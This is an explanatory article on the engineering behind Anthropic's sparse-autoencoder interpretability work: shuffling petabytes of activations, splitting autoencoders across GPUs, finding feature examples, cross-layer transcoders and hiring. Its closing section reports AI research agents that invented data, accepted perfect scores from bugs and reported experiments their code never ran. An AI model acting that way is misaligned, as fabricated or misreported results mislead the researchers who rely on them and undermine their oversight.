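# Anthropic's "The Engineering Challenges of Scaling Interpretability" (June 2024)

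## The post and the research behind it

"The Engineering Challenges of Scaling Interpretability" is a blog post that the AI company Anthropic published with a video in June 2024. It describes the engineering behind *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), which Templeton, Conerly and colleagues had published the month before. That paper is about mechanistic interpretability, the branch of research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. According to *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a summary by the consultancy OwnYourAI.com, Anthropic's central claim was that as models grow, the main bottleneck in understanding them is large-scale engineering and no longer theory alone. Anthropic illustrated this with two problems, shuffling a huge dataset and displaying the results, and invited engineers to apply for jobs.

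The post still has readers mainly because Anthropic keeps referring people to it. Its job advertisements *Research Engineer, Interpretability* and *Research Scientist, Interpretability* link to the text and the video. Anthropic describes the post in a later version of the engineering advertisement as "directly relevant to this role" and adds that engineering and infrastructure "have become a bottleneck". The underlying problem also remains. Training the same kind of tool at scale can still take several terabytes of stored data, according to the paper *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (November 2026).

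### Activations, features and superposition

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, every token has a vector called the residual stream, which each layer reads from and adds to. Anyone with access to the model can record these numbers, but they aren't labeled with what they represent.

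Attempts to label individual neurons mostly fail. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A high value on that neuron is therefore little evidence of what the model is processing. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

Their leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions. A 512-dimensional space has only 512 mutually perpendicular directions but far more that are nearly perpendicular, so a network can represent many more than 512 concepts if each has its own direction and the directions can overlap slightly. The overlap does little harm as long as concepts are sparse, meaning that most of them are absent from any given text. On this view, the natural unit of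 analysis is the feature, a direction in activation space that stands for one concept, rather than the neuron, where many features overlap. Bricken and colleagues stayed agnostic about whether models really consist of features or features are only a convenient description.

Anthropic's researchers first tried to avoid the problem by training models without superposition. They allowed only a few neurons to be active at once, but the neurons were still polysemantic. Bricken and colleagues explain why with a toy case that has one on/off neuron and four equally likely next tokens, A to D.

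- If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts A perfectly but has to spread its bets over three tokens the rest of the time. Its average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82.
- If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always chooses between two tokens, and its loss is ln 2, or about 0.69.

Neurons that mix several features give better predictions, so ordinary training favours them. The remaining option was to train the model as usual and recover the features afterwards.

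This recovery is called dictionary learning. It means finding a large set of directions such that each activation vector is approximately a sum of a few of them. Inferring a long list of feature values from a much shorter list of activations is possible only because of sparsity, meaning that few of the values are nonzero at once. Even then, the exact problem is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows an efficient method that solves every case.

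### The sparse autoencoder

Bricken and colleagues tried several classic dictionary-learning methods but settled on a weaker one, the sparse autoencoder (SAE). They chose it partly because it easily handles very large datasets, which they thought necessary for a model trained on a broad range of text. They also worried that a stronger algorithm might find features the model could not use. So scalability was already a criterion in 2023, when they were studying a tiny model.

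An SAE is a network of two layers. In the version that Templeton and colleagues used, the first layer, the encoder, computes how active each feature is:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(e_i \cdot x + a_i)$$

Here $x$ is the model's activation vector for one token, a list of $D$ numbers that the researchers rescaled to a standard size. The index $i$ runs over the $F$ features of the dictionary, where $F$ is much larger than $D$. The vector $e_i$ holds the learned encoder weights for feature $i$, and the number $a_i$ is a learned offset. ReLU replaces any negative result with zero, so each feature's activation is zero or positive.

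The second layer, the decoder, rebuilds the activation vector from the active features:

$$\hat{x} = c + f_1(x)\, d_1 + f_2(x)\, d_2 + \dots + f_F(x)\, d_F$$

The rebuilt vector is $\hat{x}$, and $c$ is another learned offset. The decoder vector $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ in the model's activation space. The decoder vectors make up the dictionary, which the researchers want to find.

Training adjusts all the weights and offsets to make the following loss as small as possible:

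$$\text{loss} = \text{average over } x \text{ of } \Big( |x - \hat{x}|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |d_i|\, f_i(x) \Big)$$

The average is over the training activations, the sum is over all $F$ features, and the upright bars denote the ordinary length of a vector. The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalizes feature activity, with a weight $\lambda$ that Templeton and colleagues set to 5. With the first term alone, the SAE could use as many features as it needed to copy the activations accurately. Under the penalty, every active feature adds to the loss, so training favors reconstructions that use few features.

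Without the factor $|d_i|$, training could cut the penalty in half by halving every $f_i$ and doubling the length of every decoder vector, which would leave the reconstruction unchanged. In 2023 the team prevented this by fixing each decoder vector's length at one. It later let the lengths vary and included them in the penalty instead. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (April 2024), a set of research notes, describes this as probably the team's most important change to the method.

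The loss rewards accurate copies made from few parts. Researchers hope those parts are concepts, but they have to check that separately because the loss doesn't measure meaning. The formulas are short, and according to Strad's *4 lessons from anthropic on scaling interpretability*, the team said in a filmed discussion of the work that the difficulty was in the distributed infrastructure rather than the mathematics.

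### From one layer to Claude 3 Sonnet

*Towards Monosemanticity*, from October 2023, tested SAEs on a one-layer transformer, about the smallest language model that posed the problem. Bricken and colleagues recorded the activations of its 512 neurons at 8 billion data points and trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 features. They examined one dictionary of 4,096 features in detail and found many of the features far easier to interpret than the neurons. They also judged, subjectively, that more training data made features "sharper".

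This left open whether the method would work on a model that people actually use. Templeton and colleagues wrote that practical engineering problems could get in the way, or that large models could operate in a fundamentally different way. They tested the method on Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model, released in March 2024. They trained SAEs on the residual stream halfway through the model. They chose the residual stream because it has fewer dimensions than the neuron layers, so the SAEs took less compute to train and run, and they chose the middle of the model because they expected it to hold the more abstract concepts.

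The researchers trained three SAEs. In each, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, which for the largest SAE is less than one feature in 100,000. Each SAE's reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained.

Many of the features did nothing. Templeton and colleagues classed a feature as dead if it stayed inactive over a sample of 10 million tokens. Subtracting the dead features gives the size of the working dictionary:

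| SAE | Features | Dead share | Live features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1M | 1,048,576 | about 2% | about 1.0 million |
| 4M | 4,194,304 | about 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 34M | 33,554,432 | about 65% | about 11.7 million |

A dictionary 32 times larger yielded about 11 times as many live features, and nearly 22 million of the largest SAE's features were dead. Defining a feature as dead if it never activates in a sample of 10 million tokens probably overcounts somewhat, because a working feature for a concept that appears once in 50 million tokens would usually look dead. Still, Templeton and colleagues treated the dead features as a defect that better training might reduce. In the April notes, Anthropic had reported that fewer than 1% of features were dead at the end of training, and the team had dropped its earlier technique for reviving them, so the defect seems to have returned with scale.

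### Scaling laws and the proxy

Training an SAE on a large model takes a lot of computation, and the team had to decide how to use a fixed amount of it. With other settings constant, the computation required grows with the number of features multiplied by the number of training steps, so an SAE with more features had to be trained for fewer steps. Each step used fresh data, so more steps also meant collecting more activations.

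Templeton and colleagues trained many SAEs across this range and recorded the lowest loss for each budget. The loss fell approximately as a power law in computation, so each doubling of the budget cut the loss by roughly the same proportion. The best number of features and the best number of steps also followed approximate power laws, with the number of features growing somewhat faster. The team used these relationships, called scaling laws, to set the training length of the 34-million-feature run, and extrapolated a similar trend to choose learning rates for the larger runs. Developers of language models use scaling laws in the same way.

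This is a large part of why engineering looked like the limit. Once a curve predicts how much the loss will fall for a given amount of computation, lowering the loss further is a matter of paying for the computation and building systems that can use it.

The curve describes the loss, though, which was only a proxy for useful features. Bricken and colleagues had looked for a metric that would show whether an SAE was working and found none satisfactory. Templeton and colleagues reported that dictionaries with a low loss tended to have interpretable features, but they had "little confidence" that their measure was the best one. Anthropic had warned in its April notes that the link between loss and usefulness might break down at sufficient scale. Later critics of SAEs emphasized this gap between loss and usefulness.

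### What the features looked like

The loss could not show whether the features were interpretable, so the team examined them directly. The best-known feature is active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on photographs of it, even though the SAE was trained only on text. For this feature and three others, Claude 3 Opus, a larger Anthropic model, rated about 1,000 activating passages each from 0 to 3 on how well they fitted the proposed concept. Passages that activated a feature strongly fitted very well, and those that activated it weakly fitted less well. Templeton and colleagues had picked these four features because they were easy to interpret, so the ratings are weak evidence about the typical feature. Better evidence comes from a comparison of 100 random features with 100 random neurons, in which the features were significantly more interpretable on average.

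These checks concern when a feature is active. To find out whether the model uses it, the team used steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by raising or lowering a feature while the model runs. When they held the bridge feature at ten times its usual maximum, Sonnet began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Raising a feature for errors in code made the model report an error in a program that had none. Anthropic turned the bridge experiment into a public demonstration, "Golden Gate Claude", which brought up the bridge in response to almost any query. According to Anthropic's *Interpretability info sheet*, it existed for only 24 hours. The demonstration gave vivid evidence that at least one feature had a strong causal effect, but it could not show that the dictionary as a whole was accurate or complete.

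The dictionary was incomplete. Sonnet could list every London borough, but the team found features for only about 60% of them in the largest SAE. Larger dictionaries covered more concepts and divided old ones more finely. A single San Francisco feature in the smallest SAE corresponded to two in the next and eleven in the largest.

Concepts that occurred more often in the training data were more likely to get their own feature. In each SAE, a concept had an even chance of getting one when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live features. Templeton and colleagues inferred that a concept found once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary of roughly a billion live features, about 85 times as many as they had. They also reasoned that the training data would have to grow in proportion to the number of features. Computation depends on the product of the two, so by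 this extrapolation it would be about 7,000 times that of the largest run.

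## The engineering problems Anthropic described

To get features out of Sonnet, the team ran the model over a large body of text, saved its activations, shuffled them and trained SAEs on them. It then searched more text for the passages that activated each feature. The post's two example problems came from the shuffling and this search. According to Strad, the video also covered a third problem, that the SAEs had grown too large for a single GPU. The contributions statement published with Templeton and colleagues' paper lists work on all three problems.

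### Shuffling the activations

A language model reads each document from beginning to end, so its activations arrive in the same order. Thousands of consecutive vectors may come from one legal contract, and the next thousands from one Python program. Training adjusts an SAE's weights after each small batch, treating the batch as a sample of the whole dataset. Anthropic's April 2024 recipe used batches of 2,048 or 4,096 vectors. A batch that came entirely from the contract would pull the SAE towards reconstructing legal prose, and a later one would pull it towards Python. Vectors from one document also resemble each other, so 4,096 of them carry less information than 4,096 from all over the dataset. Strad reports the video's explanation that a model can pick up patterns from the order of its training data if the data isn't shuffled. OpenMOSS's *Train SAEs*, the guide to an open-source SAE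 library, describes the usual remedy of mixing vectors across documents and across positions within them.

Shuffling a small dataset takes a few lines of code, which load all the vectors into memory, put them in random order and write them out again. This method fails at scale because activations take up far more space than text. *Llama Scope* (2024), a project that trained SAEs on the open model Llama-3.1-8B, needed 2 bytes to store a token of text and about 8,000 bytes for its activations.

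*Enterprise AI Analysis* puts Anthropic's shuffle at 100 terabytes (TB). At *Llama Scope*'s rate, 100 TB would hold the activations for about 12 billion tokens, whose text would fit in 25 gigabytes (GB). Strad and an Anthropic job advertisement reposted by The Rundown AI both mention petabytes (PB), or thousands of terabytes. The smaller figure may refer to one dataset and the larger to everything the team collected. Either amount is far more than an ordinary server can hold in memory.

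According to *Enterprise AI Analysis*, the team's first solution read the entire dataset again for each chunk of output and became a bottleneck lasting several days. Suppose each job has 100 GB of memory. The shuffled dataset then consists of 1,000 chunks of 100 GB, each produced by a separate job. The program first assigns every vector to a random chunk. Each job then reads all 100 TB, keeps the vectors assigned to its chunk, shuffles them in memory and writes them out. Each job discards 99.9% of what it reads, and together the jobs read 100 PB to rearrange 100 TB. For a dataset of size $N$ and a memory of size $M$, the jobs read $N^2/M$ in total, so doubling the data quadruples the reading.

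*Enterprise AI Analysis* calls the replacement a multi-pass distributed shuffle. The standard algorithm of this type, with the same illustrative numbers, works in two passes:

1. Split the input into 1,000 pieces of 100 GB. Each job reads one piece and sends every vector in it to one of 1,000 buckets, picking the bucket at random.
2. Each job loads one bucket into memory, puts its vectors in random order and writes them out. The buckets, joined end to end, form the shuffled dataset.

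The jobs now read every vector twice, a total of 200 TB, which is one five-hundredth of the earlier total. If each job could read or write 1 GB a second, a job would take about 28 hours in the first scheme and about seven minutes in the second. But the second scheme requires a second round of writing and another 100 TB of temporary space.

The two-pass shuffle still makes every possible ordering of the dataset equally likely, because each vector has the same chance of landing in any bucket and the second pass removes any original order left inside a bucket. The buckets are also almost equal in size. A 100 GB bucket holds about 12 million vectors, and chance typically changes that number by only a few thousand, so a small reserve of memory is enough.

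Larger datasets need more buckets, because each bucket has to fit in memory, but the number of buckets has a practical limit. Storage systems handle long stretches of data much faster than small scattered pieces, so a job collects vectors for each bucket in a buffer and writes them out together. A job with 100 GB of memory can give each buffer up to 100 MB if there are 1,000 buckets, but only 100 KB if there are a million, which makes the writes small again. More buckets also mean more fragments. To shuffle 1 PB in two passes, 10,000 jobs would each write to 10,000 buckets, creating 100 million fragments.

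A third pass avoids this. The jobs first scatter the petabyte into 100 buckets of 10 TB, then scatter each of those into 100 buckets of 100 GB, and finally shuffle the small buckets in memory. They read 3 PB instead of 2 PB but create only about 2 million fragments. In general, with $B$ buckets at each scattering step, $p$ passes can shuffle a dataset of size $M \times B^{\,p-1}$. With 100 GB of memory ($M$) and 1,000 buckets ($B$), two passes can shuffle 100 TB and three can shuffle 100 PB.

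The following illustration assumes 100 GB of memory per job:

| Dataset | Read by the first method | Read by the multi-pass method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 TB | 10 TB | 2 TB (two passes) |
| 10 TB | 1 PB | 20 TB (two passes) |
| 100 TB | 100 PB | 200 TB (two passes) |
| 1 PB | 10,000 PB | 3 PB (three passes) |

SAE training does not strictly require storing and shuffling all the activations in advance. *Llama Scope* used a buffer instead. Its language model filled the buffer with fresh activations, and the SAE trained on them in random order. Whenever half the buffer was empty, the model refilled it and the program shuffled it again. This saves a great deal of disk space, but a vector mixes only with others that are in the buffer at the same time, and a later training run has to compute the activations again. Templeton and colleagues saved their activations beforehand, which made the huge shuffle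 necessary. Saving them suits a team that trains many SAEs on one layer, as Anthropic did to find its scaling laws, because the team can reuse the stored data.

### Splitting the autoencoder across GPUs

The largest SAE that Bricken and colleagues trained had 512 inputs and 131,072 features, so its encoder and decoder together had about 134 million weights. At four bytes each, the weights take up about half a gigabyte, which fits easily on one GPU.

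Anthropic has not disclosed the width of Sonnet's residual stream, so any figure for the later SAEs depends on an assumption. With a width of 4,096, the largest would have

$$2 \times 33{,}554{,}432 \times 4{,}096 \approx 275 \text{ billion weights}$$

At four bytes each, the weights take up 1.1 TB. Training needs more memory because Anthropic's recipe used Adam, a common optimizer that keeps running averages of each weight's gradient (how the loss changes as the weight changes) and of the gradient's square. That brings the total to 3.3 TB, not counting the gradients themselves. Nvidia's H100, a leading GPU at the time, had 80 GB of memory, so the SAE would have needed at least 42 of them just to store these numbers.

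The simplest way to use many GPUs is data parallelism. Each GPU holds a complete copy of the SAE and processes a different part of the batch, and then the GPUs average their gradients. This speeds up training but doesn't reduce the memory each GPU needs, because each one still holds the whole SAE. According to the contributions statement, Adly Templeton therefore implemented tensor parallelism, which splits the SAE's weights across chips.

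An SAE is well suited to this, because its reconstruction is a sum over features. Suppose that 64 GPUs each hold the encoder and decoder weights of 524,288 features. For each token:

1. Every GPU receives the activation vector $x$ and computes how active its own features are. It needs nothing from the other GPUs.
2. Each GPU multiplies its active features by their decoder vectors and adds up the results. This gives a partial reconstruction of 4,096 numbers.
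3. The GPUs add their partial reconstructions together, and with the decoder offset this gives the full $\hat{x}$.
4. Each GPU compares $\hat{x}$ with $x$ and uses the error to update its own weights.

The GPUs exchange a large amount of data only in the third step. For a batch of 4,096 tokens, a partial reconstruction takes up about 67 MB at four bytes per number, whereas under data parallelism the GPUs would have to combine 1.1 TB of gradients after every batch. *Gemma Scope* (2024), Google DeepMind's collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models, supports this reasoning. Google DeepMind found that splitting the weights needed very little communication between chips and used that method for all but the smallest SAEs. For those, moving data onto the chips took longer than the update, so it split the data instead.

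Besides memory, training time was probably another reason to use many GPUs. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token, or 1.65 trillion operations per token for the whole SAE at the assumed width. In its April recipe, Anthropic suggested a default of 200,000 steps, or about 820 million tokens at 4,096 tokens per step. Even if the SAE fitted on a single GPU, one doing 400 trillion useful operations a second would take about 39 days to process them.

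In this illustration, the largest SAE's dead features have nearly 180 billion weights, which still used memory and computation on every step. Sharding let the team train the SAE despite this waste.

### Finding the texts that activate each feature

A trained SAE is a set of directions identified only by number. Someone has to read passages that activate feature 31,164,353 of the largest SAE to learn that it responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. Templeton and colleagues collected the passages that activated each feature most strongly, and random passages from several ranges of activation strength between zero and the maximum. The random passages show how much vaguer a feature's meaning becomes as its activation weakens.

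The text came from The Pile and Common Crawl, two standard research datasets, rather than Anthropic's own training data. This text included none of the chat-formatted conversations Anthropic used to fine-tune Claude, so features specific to those conversations might not show up clearly.

According to *Enterprise AI Analysis*, the pipeline had to cover millions of features and 100 million data points. If each data point is one token, a complete table for the largest SAE would have 3.4 quadrillion cells and take up about 13 PB at four bytes per cell. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, so at most about 30 billion cells would be nonzero. Storing only those cells, with four bytes each for the feature number, token number and activation strength, would take no more than 360 GB.

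That leaves the problem of order. The SAE produces all the features for one token together, whereas a researcher wants all the tokens for one feature. *Enterprise AI Analysis* describes Anthropic's solution only as several passes of sharding and aggregation, that is, of splitting up the data and combining the results. With illustrative numbers, such a pipeline could work like this:

1. Split the text among 1,000 jobs with 100,000 tokens each. Each job runs the SAE on its tokens and saves up to 30 million nonzero entries.
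2. Each job sorts its entries into 1,000 files by feature number, so that the first file covers roughly the first 33,500 features.
3. A second set of jobs collects the files for one range of features each. For every feature, the job keeps the 20 strongest examples, some random examples from each band and a count of how often each strength occurs.
4. Further jobs look up the text around each chosen example and compute the feature's strength on the neighbouring tokens, so that the display can highlight them.

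The regrouping resembles the two-pass shuffle, but uses the feature number instead of a random bucket. Jobs can also discard data early when collecting top examples. A passage among a feature's 20 strongest overall must also be among the 20 strongest in its own portion of the text, so each job needs to keep only its own top 20 for each feature. A pipeline that discards data early needs an extra pass to fill the bands, because their boundaries depend on the feature's maximum strength, which isn't known until all the text has been processed.

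A sample of 100 million tokens contains few examples of rare concepts. A concept found once in 12 million tokens, roughly the rarest that the largest SAE had an even chance of capturing, would appear about eight times in the sample, too few to fill a display of 20 passages. Researchers would therefore have the least evidence about the rare features that were a main reason for training a bigger dictionary. Collecting more examples would require running the SAE over more text.

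The pipeline gave researchers access to every feature, but there were too many to review by hand, so they had to decide which ones to examine. Spending one minute on each of the 11.7 million live features would take one person almost a century of full-time work. The team used Claude to write and test explanations of features, and built tools that showed which features were active on a given prompt. Templeton and colleagues still called exploration at this scale "an important open problem" that their paper did not solve.

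### When to replace quick code

The first shuffle was reasonable for small datasets. For a 1 TB dataset, it would have read 10 TB in total, which ten jobs could do in under 20 minutes at 1 GB a second each. According to Strad, the team used the shuffle in the video to illustrate a judgement it had to make repeatedly. The team was doing research to make AI systems safer, so it didn't need to polish every experiment like a commercial product. But when many experiments depend on the same slow code, it slows them all down. As the datasets grew, shuffling increasingly delayed experiments, until the team decided a new method was worth the time to design.

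The problem with the shuffle was unusually easy to foresee for anyone who expected larger datasets, because the team needed a shuffle for every new dataset and the work the old program had to do grew with the square of the data. It is harder to know how much care to spend on an experiment that may fail and never run again. Strad reports that the team considered this foresight an important skill for its researchers.

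SAE training code needs care because small bugs in it are hard to notice. The SAE can still train and produce features that are only slightly worse. In April 2024, Anthropic's researchers were generally excited by any change that consistently lowered the loss by at least 1%, so a bug with a similar effect could easily hide a real improvement. The team regularly trained a standard set of SAEs, which gave it a baseline for new experiments and revealed changes that had accidentally made results worse. It also built a system that ran long chains of dependent jobs automatically and could rerun selected parts. Nine people joined Templeton in cleaning up the code, when the whole interpretability team had 18 members.

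Researchers can quickly write throwaway experiments if the underlying shuffle, training code and displays are reliable. The advertisement that The Rundown AI reposted is for people who can design a code base in which anyone can "quickly code experiments" and analyse the results without running into bugs.

Strad notes that the team's methods kept changing too, which affects which parts are worth building well. A good shuffle is useful for almost anything researchers might train on stored activations, but code that splits an SAE's features across GPUs is useful only while they keep training large SAEs.

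## The case that engineering is the limit

Slow shuffles and full GPUs held up one team's experiments. Anthropic's larger claim was that engineering limits how well anyone can understand large models. *Enterprise AI Analysis* and Strad report parts of this argument without setting out its steps, which seem to be:

1. Interpretability methods that work on small models also work on large ones.
2. The main obstacle to running them on large models is a lack of suitable systems.
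3. Engineers can build those systems, so hiring more of them will speed up understanding.

### Why the argument is plausible

The evidence that methods carry over to larger models comes mostly from Claude 3 Sonnet. Templeton and colleagues took an approach that Bricken and colleagues had tested on 512 neurons, changed the training recipe and found interpretable features in a commercial model. Anthropic had already overcome one apparent limit by April 2024. Under the 2023 recipe, very large dictionaries often had a higher loss, many dead features or many nearly identical ones. Under the new recipe, the loss fell consistently as dictionaries grew to several million features, for transformers of various sizes. The dead features in the largest Sonnet SAE could also be due to the training recipe rather than the method itself, though the earlier improvement doesn't guarantee that this problem can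 be fixed.

The claim that engineering is the limit is most convincing for the largest runs. Researchers can't train an SAE that doesn't fit on one GPU until someone writes the code to split it. In other cases engineering only saves time, but that time matters because researchers who wait days for each dataset test fewer ideas.

Anthropic's position is that research and engineering can't be separated, so hiring engineers adds to understanding rather than just keeping machines running for scientists. In its advertisement for research scientists, Anthropic looks for people who see the two as "two sides of the same coin" and says that every team member writes code, runs experiments and interprets results. Strad reports that the team valued people who could handle a wide range of tasks over narrow experts.

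OpenAI's work on GPT-4 followed a similar pattern. According to the contributions statement in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024), Leo Gao wrote the SAE training code, including its low-level GPU routines, and designed one of the metrics for judging the results. Jeff Wu built the website for viewing features and studied a group of features that were active unusually often.

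This is a good reason to hire engineers who want to do research. It also weakens the contrast between engineering and science, because a team whose members do both can't easily tell which one it is short of.

### The hiring appeal

In July 2024, the month after the post, Anthropic advertised for research engineers with at least five to ten years' experience building software. Applicants had to be productive in Python and want to learn more about machine learning research. Experience with language models or GPUs was an advantage, but the advertisement didn't list experience in interpretability or any other research as a requirement. The salary range was $280,000 to $625,000.

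In April 2024, Anthropic estimated that there were perhaps 50 full-time jobs in mechanistic interpretability worldwide. Its own team had 17 people, about a third of that total, and had hired 10 people during 2023. Five more engineers would have enlarged the team by almost 30% and the field by a tenth, so a few good engineers could plausibly have made a visible difference. But a field that small was probably short of scientists too, and Anthropic was planning to hire for several roles.

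Anthropic later changed its mind about whether engineers need research experience, apparently twice. After publishing its work on circuits in 2025, it asked engineers for some experience in empirical AI research. Anthropic now tells applicants in its current advertisement that "no research experience is required". It argues that the skills carry over from work on ordinary language models, because training a large SAE resembles training the model and because researchers need a version of the model whose activations they can edit while it runs.

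The sentence that calls engineering a bottleneck is also new since the 2024 advertisement, and Anthropic links the bottleneck to its research maturing. The typical projects still include collecting and shuffling petabytes of activations. A newer responsibility is to help bring interpretability into safety audits of frontier models. These audits have deadlines and may have to finish before the company releases the model. That leaves less time than in ordinary research to rerun a failed experiment, so reliability matters more than it did in 2024.

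Anthropic was recruiting engineers, so it had an interest in saying that the field lacked them. Its job advertisements are good evidence of what it wanted to hire for, but weaker evidence of what limits interpretability. The resources other teams needed to run similar methods are a better test.

### Collecting activations from a trillion-parameter model

One detailed account is Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*. Goodfire, an interpretability company, wanted to train an SAE on Kimi K2 Thinking, a model with a trillion parameters. It estimated that this would take billions of tokens, compared with tens of millions for a useful SAE on a smaller model. At 100 tokens a second, a plausible speed for simple code, collecting activations for 3 billion tokens would take nearly a year.

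Companies that serve language models to customers already have much faster software, called inference servers. These servers get their speed partly by rearranging the work. They combine tokens from unrelated documents into one batch and cut long documents into pieces, so the activations come out jumbled. Writing them to disk directly would also make the GPUs wait. Goodfire modified an open-source server, SGLang, to do the following:

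1. The server copies each activation to a spare area of GPU memory, and the model carries on immediately.
2. A separate process moves the copy to the computer's main memory.
3. Another process sorts the activations back into their original documents, labels each with its position in the text, compresses them and writes them to disk.

Kimi K2 Thinking was spread over eight GPUs. Goodfire recorded the activations at a point where the GPUs had just combined their results, so it didn't need to write code to assemble the parts. Goodfire also didn't support collecting activations while the model generates text, because an SAE can learn from existing text.

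A machine with eight GPUs processed 14,000 tokens a second. Ten such machines finished the 3 billion tokens in about six hours, whereas Goodfire estimates that a simpler approach on the same hardware would have taken close to a week. The compressed activations from just one layer filled about 33 TB. A team could wait a week once, but probably not for every new layer or dataset.

Goodfire trained an SAE on the data and used its features to steer the model's reasoning as the model wrote it. The steering tool reused the modified server, so the work of modifying it was useful more than once. Goodfire illustrated the features with examples, so the project is better evidence that SAEs can run at this scale than that they capture most of what such a model represents. Goodfire's account ended with an invitation to apply for jobs.

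### Storage and training costs elsewhere

Google DeepMind faced the same demands for storage and computation on much smaller models because it covered every layer. For *Gemma Scope*, it trained more than 400 SAEs, with over 30 million features in total, on models of 2 to 27 billion parameters, and saved about 22 PB of activations. Google DeepMind (2024) estimated the computation at about 15% of that used to train the 9-billion-parameter model, excluding one part of that model's training.

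Reading the data was as much of a problem as storing it. In one configuration, eight of Google's TPU chips trained an SAE with 131,072 features on a batch of 4,096 tokens in 45 milliseconds. At that speed, training on 8 billion tokens takes about a day. The activations for those tokens fill about 110 TB for a single location in the 9-billion-parameter model, so the disks have to supply more than a gigabyte per second. Google DeepMind often trained several SAEs on the same activations, so it built shared servers that read the data once and passed it to all of them. It kept the activations because storing them for 10 to 100 days typically cost less than a tenth as much as recomputing them.

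Some of this engineering may be unnecessary. For *Gemma Scope*, Google DeepMind shuffled activations in groups of about a million instead of shuffling the whole dataset. It guessed that a perfect shuffle would not help much, but didn't test this systematically. If the guess is right, the full shuffle that delayed Anthropic's experiments may have been more thorough than SAE training requires.

*Llama Scope*, led from Fudan University, trained 256 SAEs covering every layer of its model and avoided most of the storage by using a buffer of fresh activations. It estimates that saving activations in advance would have required about 2 TB of storage and a disk speed of at least 500 megabytes a second. Its own method can train an SAE on a single Nvidia A100 GPU. For larger SAEs, the researchers put a complete copy of the language model on each GPU and split only the SAE across the GPUs.

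Research can also shrink an engineering problem. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* kept the total amount of SAE training fixed and varied the number of distinct activations used. Beyond some point, adding new activations barely improved reconstruction, so the researchers could store a smaller set and replay it for the rest of training. A team that does this can reduce its storage needs instead of hiring people to manage more storage.

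### Cross-layer transcoders

New methods can also make the engineering harder. An SAE shows which features are active at one point in a model, but not how the model computes one feature from another. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, March 2025) introduced Anthropic's method for following those steps, which relies on the cross-layer transcoder.

Most transformer layers have an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a part made of neurons, called a multilayer perceptron (MLP). A transcoder learns to reproduce an MLP's output from its input using a few active features. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and all later ones:

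$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W^{k \to \ell} a^{k}$$

Here $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ is the reconstructed MLP output at layer $\ell$, and $a^{k}$ lists the activations of the features that read from layer $k$. The matrix $W^{k \to \ell}$ contains the decoder weights those features use to write to layer $\ell$.

These connections require many more weights and much more storage for activations. The smaller of the two models in the paper has 17 layers with MLPs. Separate transcoders for each layer would need 17 decoder matrices, but a cross-layer transcoder needs 17 + 16 + … + 1 = 153. On average, each feature has nine decoder vectors and one encoder vector, while an SAE feature has one of each, so the same number of features takes five times as many weights. Training also uses the input and output of every MLP, which is 34 vectors per token instead of one. If one layer's activations filled 100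 TB, storing all of these would take 3.4 PB.

Ameisen and colleagues trained versions with up to 10 million features for the small model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. They used these versions to draw attribution graphs, which show how a model arrived at a particular output. The nodes are mainly active features and prompt tokens, and each connection shows how strongly one node directly raises or lowers another. In one example, the small model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In the graph, features for the words Digital, Analytics and Group lead to features that promote each word's first letter, and these together favour "DAG".

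Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of connections. A pruning program removes about nine-tenths of the nodes while losing about a fifth of the explained behaviour. The remaining graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections, so the team built an interactive display for exploring it. Anthropic had faced a similar but easier display problem with its SAEs a year earlier.

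The results are some evidence that scale helps. When the researchers replaced the small model's MLPs with their largest transcoder, its most likely next token matched the original model's on half of the test prompts, and larger transcoders matched more often than smaller ones. Ameisen and colleagues judged the clearer graphs worth the "significant up-front cost and effort". They also wrote that separate transcoders for each layer, or even plain neurons, could produce useful insights. The extra engineering therefore improved an analysis that was already possible in a cruder form.

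Google DeepMind soon faced the same engineering demands. Its second collection, *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), covers Gemma 3 models of 270 million to 27 billion parameters and required about 110 PB of stored data and more than a trillion trained parameters. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues describe the engineering as harder than before, partly because the weights and basic computation in multi-layer methods grow with the square of the number of layers. They split the weights across many chips and skipped calculations for inactive features, using a variant of Leo Gao's GPU routines from OpenAI, which reduced the growth in computation to roughly the number of layers. Even so, they trained cross-layer transcoders for only the two smallest models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters, probably in large part because of cost.

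Anthropic could solve its 2024 problems and still report a bottleneck partly because the team's goals grew along with its infrastructure, from one layer of a model to all of them.

### Whether AI agents ease the shortage

If engineering work is the limit, AI agents that write code should ease it. Goodfire reports in *You and Your Research Agent* that all its researchers and engineers use AI tools daily. When asked to find interesting features in an SAE for a genomics model, one of its agents rediscovered a feature that human researchers had reported in a paper.

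Agents had more trouble judging whether an experiment had worked. Programmers can test whether new code works, but a research result rarely comes with such a test. Goodfire found that agents sometimes invented data when they couldn't obtain the real dataset, or accepted a perfect score that came from a bug. It concluded that the time people need to check results was increasingly the bottleneck. Goodfire was using models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, which newer ones have overtaken, and it expected many of the faults to fade. *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, likewise argues that automation won't advance the field unless researchers also automate some of the evaluation. It describes agents that reported experiments their code had not run.

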